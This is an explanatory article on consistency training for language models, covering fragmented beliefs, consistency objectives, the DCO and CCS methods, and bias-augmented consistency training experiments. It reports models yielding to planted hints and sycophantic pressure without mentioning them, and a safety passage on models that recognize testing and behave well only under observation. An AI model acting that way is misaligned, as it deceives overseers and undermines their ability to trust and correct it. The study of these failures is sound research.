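# Consistency training and the integration of fragmented beliefs in language models

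## Inconsistent answers and what it would mean to integrate them

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by predicting the reply. Its answer can change with features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the truth, such as a guess by the user, a multiple-choice layout or the language of the question. Consistency training is a family of methods for reducing these changes by rewarding a model for giving matching outputs, or having matching internal states, on related prompts, without labels for the true answer. The main open question is whether these methods integrate a model's knowledge or only make its outputs agree.

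A model that can add will answer 42 when someone asks for the sum of 15 and 27. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, illustrates how a prompt can change that answer. A bracketed line, supposedly from the system, gives the answer as 40, and the model writes that 15 + 27 = 40 without mentioning the line. Recorded cases are similar. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, a question about oil spills. When the question was asked plainly, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients. When the prompt favoured another option, it argued that oil breaks down and leaves plants with more nutrients on balance. Either argument could seem plausible on its own, so a reader would need to see both to notice the inconsistency.

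Prompts like these are *equivalent*, meaning that they express the same question and have the same correct answer but differ in wording, framing, format or language. A model has a *fragmented belief* when information guides its behaviour in some contexts but not in others where it is equally relevant.

A model that has given in to a false answer can often still produce the right one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that a model answered a factual question correctly in two wordings, then had a user push a false answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, gave in on 300 of 313 questions. In a controlled follow-up on 46 such failures, it answered the same closing question correctly 16 times when given the full conversation, and 42 times when given only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. For the Qwen and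 DeepSeek models in the same follow-up, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A model's accuracy also depends on the format of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 11 frontier models averaged 66% on a set of hard science questions in multiple-choice form and 51% on the same questions without the options. Some of that gap is due to lucky guesses, but guessing explains much less of a result in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), where additional training cut a model's score on open-ended trivia from 63.1 to 43.8 while its multiple-choice score on matched facts barely changed. Guessing could help the model on multiple-choice questions both before and after the training, so the model seems to have become worse at recalling facts without answer options.

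Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models the same 3,300 questions in six European languages. Average accuracy was 51% in English and 45% in Dutch. So on average, the models got at least 6% of the questions right in one of these languages and wrong in the other. The true share may be much larger, because questions a model got right only in Dutch offset those it got right only in English. Models differ widely in how consistent they are across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on political ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, and a Mistral model did so 50.0% of the time.

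### Divided information in people

The idea of fragmentation comes from philosophy. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis described having once believed that Nassau Street ran more or less east to west, that the nearby railroad ran more or less north to south, and that the two were close to parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis used different fragments of them in different situations and never drew on them all at once. Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) likewise allowed that a person's dispositions at one time may arise from several belief states. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo turned this into an account of what information is available for which task. In their example, when someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he is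 stuck. Whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H has no good yes-or-no answer, so Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which lists the information available to him under each kind of condition.

The table records which task produces which answer, as well as the inconsistency itself. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist draw a fat, beardless one, and a second witness with the opposite pattern. Both are confused about whether the man had a beard. Anyone who wants to help them needs to know which task draws on the better memory, and anyone who plans to integrate a model's answers needs to know which tasks draw out the better ones.

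"Belief" here means a pattern of behaviour and information use, and the term doesn't imply any view about minds. Elga and Rayo stay neutral about the mechanism underlying an access table. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems, measuring stated beliefs and behaviour and leaving internal representations for later work.

### How models learn, and why they need not agree with themselves

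In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent a single state of mind as a family of probability assignments, each tied to a situation of choice. A language model has this form by construction, since for each prompt *x* it assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y*. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. A different prompt yields a different distribution. The two distributions share only the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions) from which it computes both.

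Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures error. The usual loss for text is *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response in the training example, −log *p*(*y* | *x*). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the response a probability of 0.9, and 1.20 if it gave 0.3. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples after the main training ends.

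Cross-entropy on an example concerns a single response. To compare two whole distributions, *p* and *q*, researchers often use the *KL divergence*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [ *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*) ], summed over all responses *y*.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose that the plain sum gives 42 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, and that adding the misleading line changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence of the plain distribution from the misled one is then 0.79, and the divergence in the other direction is 1.03. A training method that uses KL divergence therefore has to choose a direction.

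Some methods instead work inside the network. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The values computed along the way are called *activations*, and they change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed as it answers.

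Ordinary training objectives don't compare a model's answers to different prompts, so they don't penalize contradictions between them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that fine-tuning maximizes a sum of log-probabilities in which every term contains one prompt and one response. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own responses, also scores each response alone. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had made the same observation about an earlier generation of models in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can still emerge as a by-product if a model is expressive enough and its data are regular and have enough coverage, but they note that the failures persist even though developers have nearly exhausted the text that is easy to obtain.

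The texts also disagree with one another. If eight documents in ten give one date for a battle and two give another, a model minimizes its loss by assigning the dates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two dissenting documents share a recognizable style, the model does better by giving the second date whenever the prompt has that style. Training on text prediction therefore rewards a model for keeping incompatible claims separate and using the context to select between them.

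### Agreement, accuracy and integration

A model is *consistent* if it gives the same answer to equivalent prompts, and *accurate* if its answers are true. When a question has one right answer, a perfectly accurate model is also consistent, because it gives that answer to every version of the question. But a model that is right 80% of the time in each of two formats may give the same answers in both, or different answers to as many as 40% of the questions, depending on how much its errors overlap.

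Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Elazar and colleagues built a baseline that ignores the subject of each question and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. On ParaRel, their collection of paraphrased factual prompts, the baseline was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. The language model BERT-large was less consistent, at 61.1%, but more accurate, at 48.1%. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) makes a related point about comparisons across languages. A model that makes the same mistakes in both languages will score well on a measure that counts only agreement.

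*Integration* is a change after which one body of information governs the answers across contexts, including contexts and consequences that were not part of the training. *Output smoothing* is a change that makes answers agree on the trained kinds of prompt while the underlying information stays divided. For example, Jack could learn by rote to respond "Beatrice Ogden" to the words "Who lives in 23-H?" and still not know what name to call at her door. Lewis's case was integration, because when his fragments of information came together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest, which was neither of the directions he had started with.

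Integration does not guarantee truth. A witness who settles on one wrong face for every purpose has a unified belief and a false one.

### Five tests for integration

Integration and output smoothing both produce matching answers on the trained prompts, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

*Transfer to untrained framings* is the simplest evidence to collect. Researchers train on some framings and measure agreement on others held out of training. If the model's answers agree only across the trained framings, the result is output smoothing. If they also agree across the held-out ones, the model has learned something more general than one cue, though perhaps only a general habit, such as disregarding users' suggestions.

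*Transfer to logical consequences* is a more demanding test. Someone with 15 dollars in one pocket and 27 in the other can buy a 41-dollar ticket if 15 and 27 make 42, but not if they make 40. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions like this, whose answers should differ depending on whether a model believes a claim or is only stating it. If no one trained the model on the follow-up answers, success is hard to attribute to smoothing. Failure is more ambiguous because the model may be unable to draw the inference at all, so a fair test first checks that it can do so when the prompt states the premise.

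Researchers can look for a *shared internal representation* in a model's activations. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) describes the hypothesis that models map different languages into a common space in their middle layers and return to the language of the prompt only afterwards. If equivalent prompts produce similar activations there, the model may be using the same information to answer them. Similarity alone is not enough, because those activations may not affect the answers. The evidence is stronger if altering them changes the answers to both prompts. Different activations don't prove that the model's beliefs are fragmented, because a model that processes a user's guess but doesn't rely on it will still have different activations from one that never saw a guess.

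Another approach is to *correct one answer and see whether the others change*. Elga and Rayo compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which has the same listings ordered by number. Correcting one leaves the other out of date. If fine-tuning changes a model's answer in English and its French answer changes too, both probably depend on a common source. If the French answer doesn't change, the model behaves like the two phone books. Pres and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring that a new fact be reflected in every answer it supports or rules out. Answers to unrelated questions must stay the same, or the correction has changed answers broadly rather than only where the new fact is relevant.

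The remaining test is whether an influence is gone or the model just doesn't mention it. Mehta planted misleading hints in questions to 11 models, and only 20.7% of the written explanations mentioned them. When asked afterwards, the models acknowledged noticing the hint in 99.4% of cases. These admissions are weak evidence, because when Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they reported some in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Explanations are no more reliable. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue and found that, for most kinds of cue, the model never mentioned it. A better measure is how much more often a model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present than when it is absent. If that difference disappears after training, the influence on the answer is gone, at least for that cue. Training has at most changed the explanation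 if the difference remains and the model's explanation doesn't mention the cue.

### When prompts are not quite equivalent

All of this assumes that the prompts should get the same answer, which is not always true. One of Mehta's hints is "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." If true, this is evidence for B. If the user is right 80% of the time, a model evenly split between A and B should move to 80% for B, while a model already 99% sure of A should remain 96% sure. The prompts with and without the hint meet the definition of equivalence because they have the same correct answer, but the information in them may support different answers. Penalizing every difference would therefore teach the model to ignore useful information.

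Dutta and colleagues measured that drawback for a procedure that runs while a model is in use and involves no training. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the procedure asked it the question again in two fresh conversations and kept the result only if the two agreed. Persistence in false answers fell from 2 cases in 200 to none. On a separate set of questions where the user's correction was genuine, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations left out the correction. Chua and colleagues avoid the problem within their training data by having the user suggest a randomly chosen option, so the suggestion carries no information about the right answer, although real users' remarks often do.

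A model can properly give different answers to two translations of the same question when the answer depends on an unstated country, as with "Who is the president?" or "What is the legal age for buying alcohol?" The language of the question is a clue to the country, but a poor one, since a question in Portuguese may come from Lisbon or Brasília. If the question names the country, its translations should get the same answer.

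Other questions have several right answers even when fully spelled out. Elazar and colleagues leave such relations out of their consistency score, since a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another has made no mistake. Manev studies cases like the nationality of a person with two citizenships, where a model may favour one valid answer in English and another in Bulgarian. The distance between the answer distributions of different languages, where zero means identical, averaged 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for occupations. When Manev told an English-prompted model to take the perspective of someone from the other culture, in 8 of 9 comparisons its answers moved towards those it gave in the other language. The model therefore had access to the information in English too, and the language of the prompt had been affecting which valid answer it gave.

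## What a consistency objective can and cannot guarantee

A consistency objective is a quantity that measures how far apart a model's responses to related prompts are, and training lowers it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form as an expected distance:

loss = E [ *d*( *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂) ) ]

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two related prompts, *f* is whatever the method compares (such as answer probabilities or activations), *d* measures how far apart the two results are, and E is the average over the training pairs. The formula does not include a correct answer.

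A distance between responses works only for prompts that should get the same answer, and "Is 42 greater than 40?" and "Is 42 at most 40?" should get opposite answers. Pres and colleagues therefore use a more general function, φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂), which scores whether related inputs received suitably related outputs. In its basic version, φ is −1 when the responses to two related prompts violate the required relation and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes its average. The relation can require that paraphrases get the same answer, that contradictory statements get logically compatible answers, or that a model's description of its own behaviour matches what it does.

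Comparing distributions and comparing sampled responses can reward different things. Suppose a model gives the truth with probability 0.7 on each of two prompts and the same falsehood with probability 0.3. The distributions match, so their KL divergence is zero. But if φ compares one sampled response from each prompt, scoring 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the responses match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and the average score is −0.42. The model can reach the maximum score of 0 only by giving the same answer to both prompts with certainty. Rewarding matching samples therefore makes a model more confident as well as more consistent, whether or not it is right.

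The method grew out of consistency regularization, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and also trains it to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) paraphrased film reviews by translating them into French and back. With 20 labelled reviews, their classifier reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000.

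### Choosing the target answer

When two answers differ, training can bring them together by changing one or both. The result depends on the *target answer*, the answer or distribution that training pulls the others toward. Many methods compute the target with a fixed copy of the model, so only the other answers change.

Suppose a model gives the truth with probability 0.7 when someone asks a question plainly, 0.6 when they paraphrase it, and 0.1 when they turn it into a multiple-choice question. The remaining probability always goes to the same falsehood. The choice of target then decides what the model learns:

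| Target | Probability of the truth in the target | Answer the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 0.70 | Truth |
| The multiple-choice question | 0.10 | Falsehood |
| The average of all three | 0.47 | Falsehood |
| A majority vote of the top answers | 1 (two votes to one) | Truth |
| The most confident answer | 0.10 | Falsehood |

Trusting one prompt over the others makes sense when there is an independent reason to think it is better. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from Chua and colleagues, trains the model to give the same response to a *wrapped prompt*, a question with an irrelevant cue added, as it gives to the *clean prompt*, the same question without the cue. The clean prompt is the one to trust because the cue carries no information about the answer. But if the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, BCT teaches it to give that wrong answer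 to both prompts.

A majority vote doesn't require a trusted prompt, but it gives the answer to every prompt equal weight. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses CALM, a method that uses the most common answer across languages as its target. Most of the models tested in the paper answer at chance level in Swahili and Yoruba, and nearly random votes from such languages can corrupt the majority answer.

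Other methods rely on confidence. Xie and colleagues skipped examples on which the classifier's top probability was below a threshold, and sharpened the remaining predictions before using them as targets. Africa and Mani test a method that samples three responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. They prove that selecting the highest-scoring response makes a fault more common if responses with higher scores are more likely to have it.

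### Empty answers and the penalty for drifting

The distance between two identical outputs is zero, whatever the outputs are. A model therefore gets a perfect consistency score if it replies "I don't know" to everything or produces the same activations for every prompt. These *degenerate solutions* satisfy the objective but make the model useless. Pres and colleagues also expect a milder version, in which a model becomes so cautious that it never says anything specific enough to contradict.

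They suggest two remedies. One is to train for consistency together with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, with a weight that balances the two. The other is to start from a trained model and penalize drift from it, usually by the KL divergence of the new model's distribution from the original one. If the new model becomes certain of a single answer, the penalty is −log of the probability that the original model gave that answer.

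Suppose a model gives the truth with probability 0.7 in English and 0.1 in a second language. In both languages it says "I don't know" with probability 0.001, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a single falsehood. The penalty for becoming certain of "I don't know" in both languages would be 13.8, compared with 2.7 for the truth and 1.3 for the falsehood. So the penalty rules out the empty answer, but it favours whatever the model already found likely, which here is the falsehood.

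### What the optimum looks like for two languages

Liu and colleagues work out exactly what a penalized objective of this kind produces. Their method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), pulls a model's answer probabilities in two languages toward a weighted combination of both.

Let *p*₁(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* in English, and *p*₂(*y*) the probability that it gives the translation of *y* when asked in the second language. Training looks for a new English distribution, *q*₁, that stays close to *p*₁ while favouring answers that are likely under *p*₂. It minimizes

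KL(*q*₁ ‖ *p*₁) − β₁ Σ *q*₁(*y*) log *p*₂(*y*),

where the *strength parameter* β₁ sets how much the second language counts. Writing out the divergence and combining the logarithms gives

Σ *q*₁(*y*) log [ *q*₁(*y*) / ( *p*₁(*y*) *p*₂(*y*)^β₁ ) ].

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between *q*₁ and the product *p*₁(*y*) *p*₂(*y*)^β₁, rescaled to sum to one. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best *q*₁ is that rescaled product. The same argument applies to the second language:

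*q*₁(*y*) ∝ *p*₁(*y*) · *p*₂(*y*)^β₁

*q*₂(*y*) ∝ *p*₂(*y*) · *p*₁(*y*)^β₂

Each language's new distribution is proportional to its old distribution multiplied by the other language's distribution raised to the power of a strength parameter. DCO trains the model to match these new distributions directly, so it doesn't have to generate new responses at every step.

If English gives the truth 0.7 and the second language gives it 0.1, then with both strengths at 1 the product is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the truth and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the falsehood. Rescaling gives the truth 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21, in both languages. The model now agrees with itself, but it has lost the right answer it used to give in English. Other starting points and strengths give different results:

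| Truth before (English, second language) | Strengths (β₁, β₂) | Truth after (English, second language) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.21, 0.21 |
| 0.7, 0.1 | 1/4, 4 | 0.57, 0.77 |
| 0.7, 0.1 | 4, 4 | below 0.001, 0.77 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.16 |

Training moves both languages toward the answer held with more confidence, whether or not it is true. When English starts with a probability of 0.9 on the true answer and the second language with 0.4, English is more confident, so both end up with the truth. A language that is evenly split has no influence. When both languages lean toward the same falsehood, as in the last row, training makes the model more confident in it, even though there was no inconsistency to remove. The formula multiplies the two distributions as if they were independent evidence, although both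 come from the same weights.

The row with both strengths at 4 shows why the strengths have to balance. The other language's original answer gets so much weight in each language that the two swap answers and still disagree. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum is consistent when β₁ × β₂ = 1 and every prompt and answer has exactly one translation in each direction. Even then, the two distributions can differ in sharpness. They rank the answers in the same order, but one may be more confident, as with 0.57 and 0.77. Liu and colleagues consider it too strict to require identical probabilities, because wording and how text is divided into tokens also affect them. One model they tested gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 when the sentence was in German.

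In the example that starts from 0.7 and 0.1, the correct answer stays ahead only if β₁ is below about 0.39. A developer cannot determine from the objective alone that β₁ should be this low. Liu and colleagues recommend giving more influence to the language in which the model is better, or trying several settings on a small validation set. Both approaches require some information about which answers are right.

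Confidence is a good guide to correctness if models are usually less confident when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on general-knowledge questions with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. It averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Combining languages should therefore correct more answers than it spoils on this test, and the theoretical optimum is more accurate than the original model in any single language. But these are averages, and the training would still spread errors in cases where the model is confident and wrong.

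### When agreement is evidence of truth

The hope that agreement leads to truth rests on the idea that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so that errors scatter while correct answers coincide. The argument has three premises:

1. The prompts have the same correct answer.
2. On each prompt, the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.
3. The errors are independent, so a wrong answer to one prompt does not make the same wrong answer more likely on another.

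If all three hold, the most common answer across several prompts is more likely to be right than the answer to any one of them. Suppose a model answers five versions of a yes-no question and is right 70% of the time on each, independently of the others. The majority is then right 84% of the time. If all five answers agree, there is a 1.4% chance that they are wrong.

The second premise can hold even if the model is wrong more often than right. If the model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, the most common of five answers is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. But if all its errors are the same popular misconception, the most common answer is right only 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than taking a single answer.

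The third premise is the weakest for a language model, because the same weights, trained on the same texts, produce every answer. Suppose the model is still right 70% of the time on each prompt, but on 20% of questions it has learned a falsehood that it gives in every version. On the other 80% it is right 87.5% of the time, independently for each version. The majority of five answers is then right 79% of the time, and adding more prompts can never raise this above 80%. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When all five answers agree, they are wrong 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the answer to a single prompt.

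People's judgments can be consistent and wrong too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports on five annotators who compared pairs of items in a task at which language models are much better than people. Labels counted as consistent if they never ranked both A above B and B above A. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% of the labels were correct on the test set, where guessing would give about 50%.

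A theorem by Xie and colleagues helps to separate what consistency contributes from what labels must supply. Two examples are linked if one is an altered copy of the other. These links divide the examples into groups, and if alterations never change the right answer, every example in a group has the same correct label. Consistency can spread a label through a whole group, but only if at least one example in the group is already labelled. With ten equally common groups and 20 randomly chosen labelled examples, a new example has a 12% chance of belonging to a group without a label.

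A language model's earlier training already makes some answers more likely than others, and without labels, these preferences take their place. Consistency training can spread a correct answer that the model favours to prompts it would otherwise have got wrong, but it can also spread a misconception that the model favours.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) offers a more positive guarantee. It proves that, under its assumptions, repeatedly making a model's outputs more coherent across equivalent inputs always reduces expected Bregman divergence, a family of error measures that includes KL divergence and squared error. Squared error shows how this guarantee can coexist with the examples above. If a model gives the truth 0.7 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, its total squared distance from certainty of the truth is 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90. Averaging the two gives 0.4 on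 both, and the distance falls to 0.72. The model has improved by this measure, although its top answer to one of the prompts has changed from right to wrong. Its distance from certainty of the falsehood has also fallen by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32, because averaging brings the model closer to every consistent state, true or false.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that, within one class of methods, seeking coherence while staying close to what is likely under a pretrained model optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The result doesn't cover typical accuracy, and the paper's experiments don't directly compare the method with others in that class.

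### Searching for truth by its consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a related method that tests whether consistency alone can identify the truth. CCS trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not a form of consistency training.

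For each yes-no question, CCS creates two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe assigns each a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimizes

[ *p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻) ]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, this term allows a degenerate solution in which the probe outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term rules that out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

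Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward particular options. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. These results suggested that CCS could recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own answers are wrong. However, the loss does not determine which side of the probe's division means "true", and for simplicity Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading was more accurate.

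*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the condition as well as truth does. For example, suppose the probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it does not. The probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. A second theorem shows that, for a symmetrical version of the loss, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss and makes any chosen set of predictions.

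The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that separated positive from negative reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%), and many CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted that opinion rather than the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

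In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the question, but explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, even though they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as a standard method that looks for the direction of greatest variation in the activations and ignores consistency. This suggests that CCS succeeded more because truth was a prominent feature in the original datasets than because of the consistency condition.

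Later work supports this explanation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their "Yes" and "No" endings, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added irrelevant features to a set of mathematics problems. A feature related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the grammatical tense mostly made a difference of less than 2 points. On another dataset, where the prompt asked for factual correctness, the predictions of every method except one matched political leaning more closely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested a case where the wanted feature is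 not prominent at all. Its algorithm, which looks for a coherent set of labels, did no better than guessing at identifying preferred poems when the hidden rule was that they mention the sun.

Consistency training does not determine whose beliefs a model's answers express. If a model answered every version of every question as the simulated character Alice would, there would be no inconsistency left to remove. Adding more logical conditions may not help because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a simulated character's beliefs can satisfy those too. Which consistent state the training reaches depends on the target and on the answers the model already tends to give.

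### The case for optimizing consistency anyway

Pres and colleagues do not claim that consistency guarantees truth, and their general formula combines the consistency term with an ordinary objective based on verified data or rewards. They argue that sycophancy, sensitivity to wording and failures to draw logical consequences are all cases where a model's answers do not relate to each other as they should, so developers should train on those relations directly instead of fixing each problem separately. They also hope that training on some consistency relations will teach a model to respect others, just as training on some instructions teaches it to follow instructions more broadly.

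One objection is that this only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to specify which prompts are related and how. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing the right response, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is plausible for paraphrases, but less so when a user's remark or the language of a question is real evidence, because then the hard part is deciding whether two prompts should get the same answer.

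They concede that consistency might make a model rigid in tasks that need sensitivity to context, and call this an open empirical question. For high-stakes uses, they think it might be worth losing some accuracy to get a model that can explain its behaviour consistently. Another objection is that general networks trained on more data have often outperformed networks with hand-designed structure. They reply that consistency training constrains a model's behaviour but leaves its architecture as flexible as before.

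In an appendix on safety, Pres and colleagues accept that a model may learn to exploit human raters if their ratings determine what counts as consistent. The risk is higher when raters judge written explanations, because people find plausible explanations persuasive. Pres and colleagues advise using human feedback sparingly. They also accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not by themselves guarantee honesty.

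The other concern is that strong pressure for consistency across many situations could lead a model to form a compact representation of what it is, how it tends to act and how people treat it. Such a model might recognize when developers are testing it. If its goals were bad, it could then behave well under observation and pursue them elsewhere. Pres and colleagues answer that tests for deception remain essential, but that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report an intention to deceive. They add that deception becomes harder to sustain as training checks more of the model's behaviour against its descriptions. This reply depends on the checks covering situations in which the model behaves badly, because a model that falsely described itself as harmless would pass any check limited to situations in which it behaves well.

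## Experiments that train a model to ignore biasing cues

BCT takes the model's own response to the clean prompt as its target. Chua and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question plainly, and save its step-by-step reasoning and its answer.
2. Add a sentence to the question in which the user favours a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved reasoning and answer when the prompt includes the added sentence.
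4. Mix in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

In one training example from Chua and colleagues, Jane thinks today is 11 March 2002, but it is actually 12 March, and the question asks for the date one week ago. On the clean prompt, the model works out that the answer is 5 March. The wrapped prompt adds "If you ask me, my answer would be E", and option E is 6 March. Training then makes the model more likely to write its original reasoning and answer 5 March despite the suggestion. Chua and colleagues used 64 versions of the suggestion, written by GPT-4, and varied its position in the prompt so that the model would not learn to ignore only one sentence in one place.

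The favoured option has to be random because a model can exploit any pattern in the cues. If the user always suggested a wrong option, the model could lower its loss by ruling out that option, so the cue would still affect its answers. When the suggestion is random, neither following nor avoiding it helps predict the saved answer.

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses might change how it reacts to cues even if the training data contain none. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same kind of responses, but paired them with the clean prompts. Any change in this *self-training control* comes from the fine-tuning itself, so only the difference between the control and the BCT model is due to training on cues.

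### How far the effect spread

Chua and colleagues measure a cue's influence with the *biased reasoning rate*, which is how often the model gives the cued answer when the cue is present minus how often it does so when the cue is absent. GPT-3.5 chose a wrong answer 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when the user didn't, so its biased reasoning rate was 23.0%.

The BCT model trained only on users' suggestions. Chua and colleagues then tested it on new sets of questions, with that cue and eight others:

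| Cue | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an option (trained) | 23.0% | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| The user doubts a correct answer and asks "Are you sure?" | 49.5% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| The conversation already contains a wrong answer from the model | 33.2% | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| The prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 35.5% | 27.5% | 10.3% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 13.5% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
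| A black square marks the right option in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 51.7% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| The examples make it look as if good bets are the ones that win | 34.4% | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about an option | 66.8% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| The model compares two responses, and their order changes | 51.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

BCT reduced the average over the eight held-out cues from 42.5% to 26.6%, while the control reduced it to 37.4%. Fine-tuning without any cues therefore accounts for about a third of the reduction, and the proportion was similar for the trained cue. The rest is transfer to untrained framings, but it was uneven. BCT cut the effect of "Are you sure?" by about two thirds but hardly changed the effect of the order of two responses. The method is limited in that last case because two responses always have some order, so there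 is no clean prompt to copy from.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, BCT raised the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 59.0%, almost the same as the trained model's 59.4% on clean prompts. Training recovered answers that the model already gave without the suggestion, but could not improve on them.

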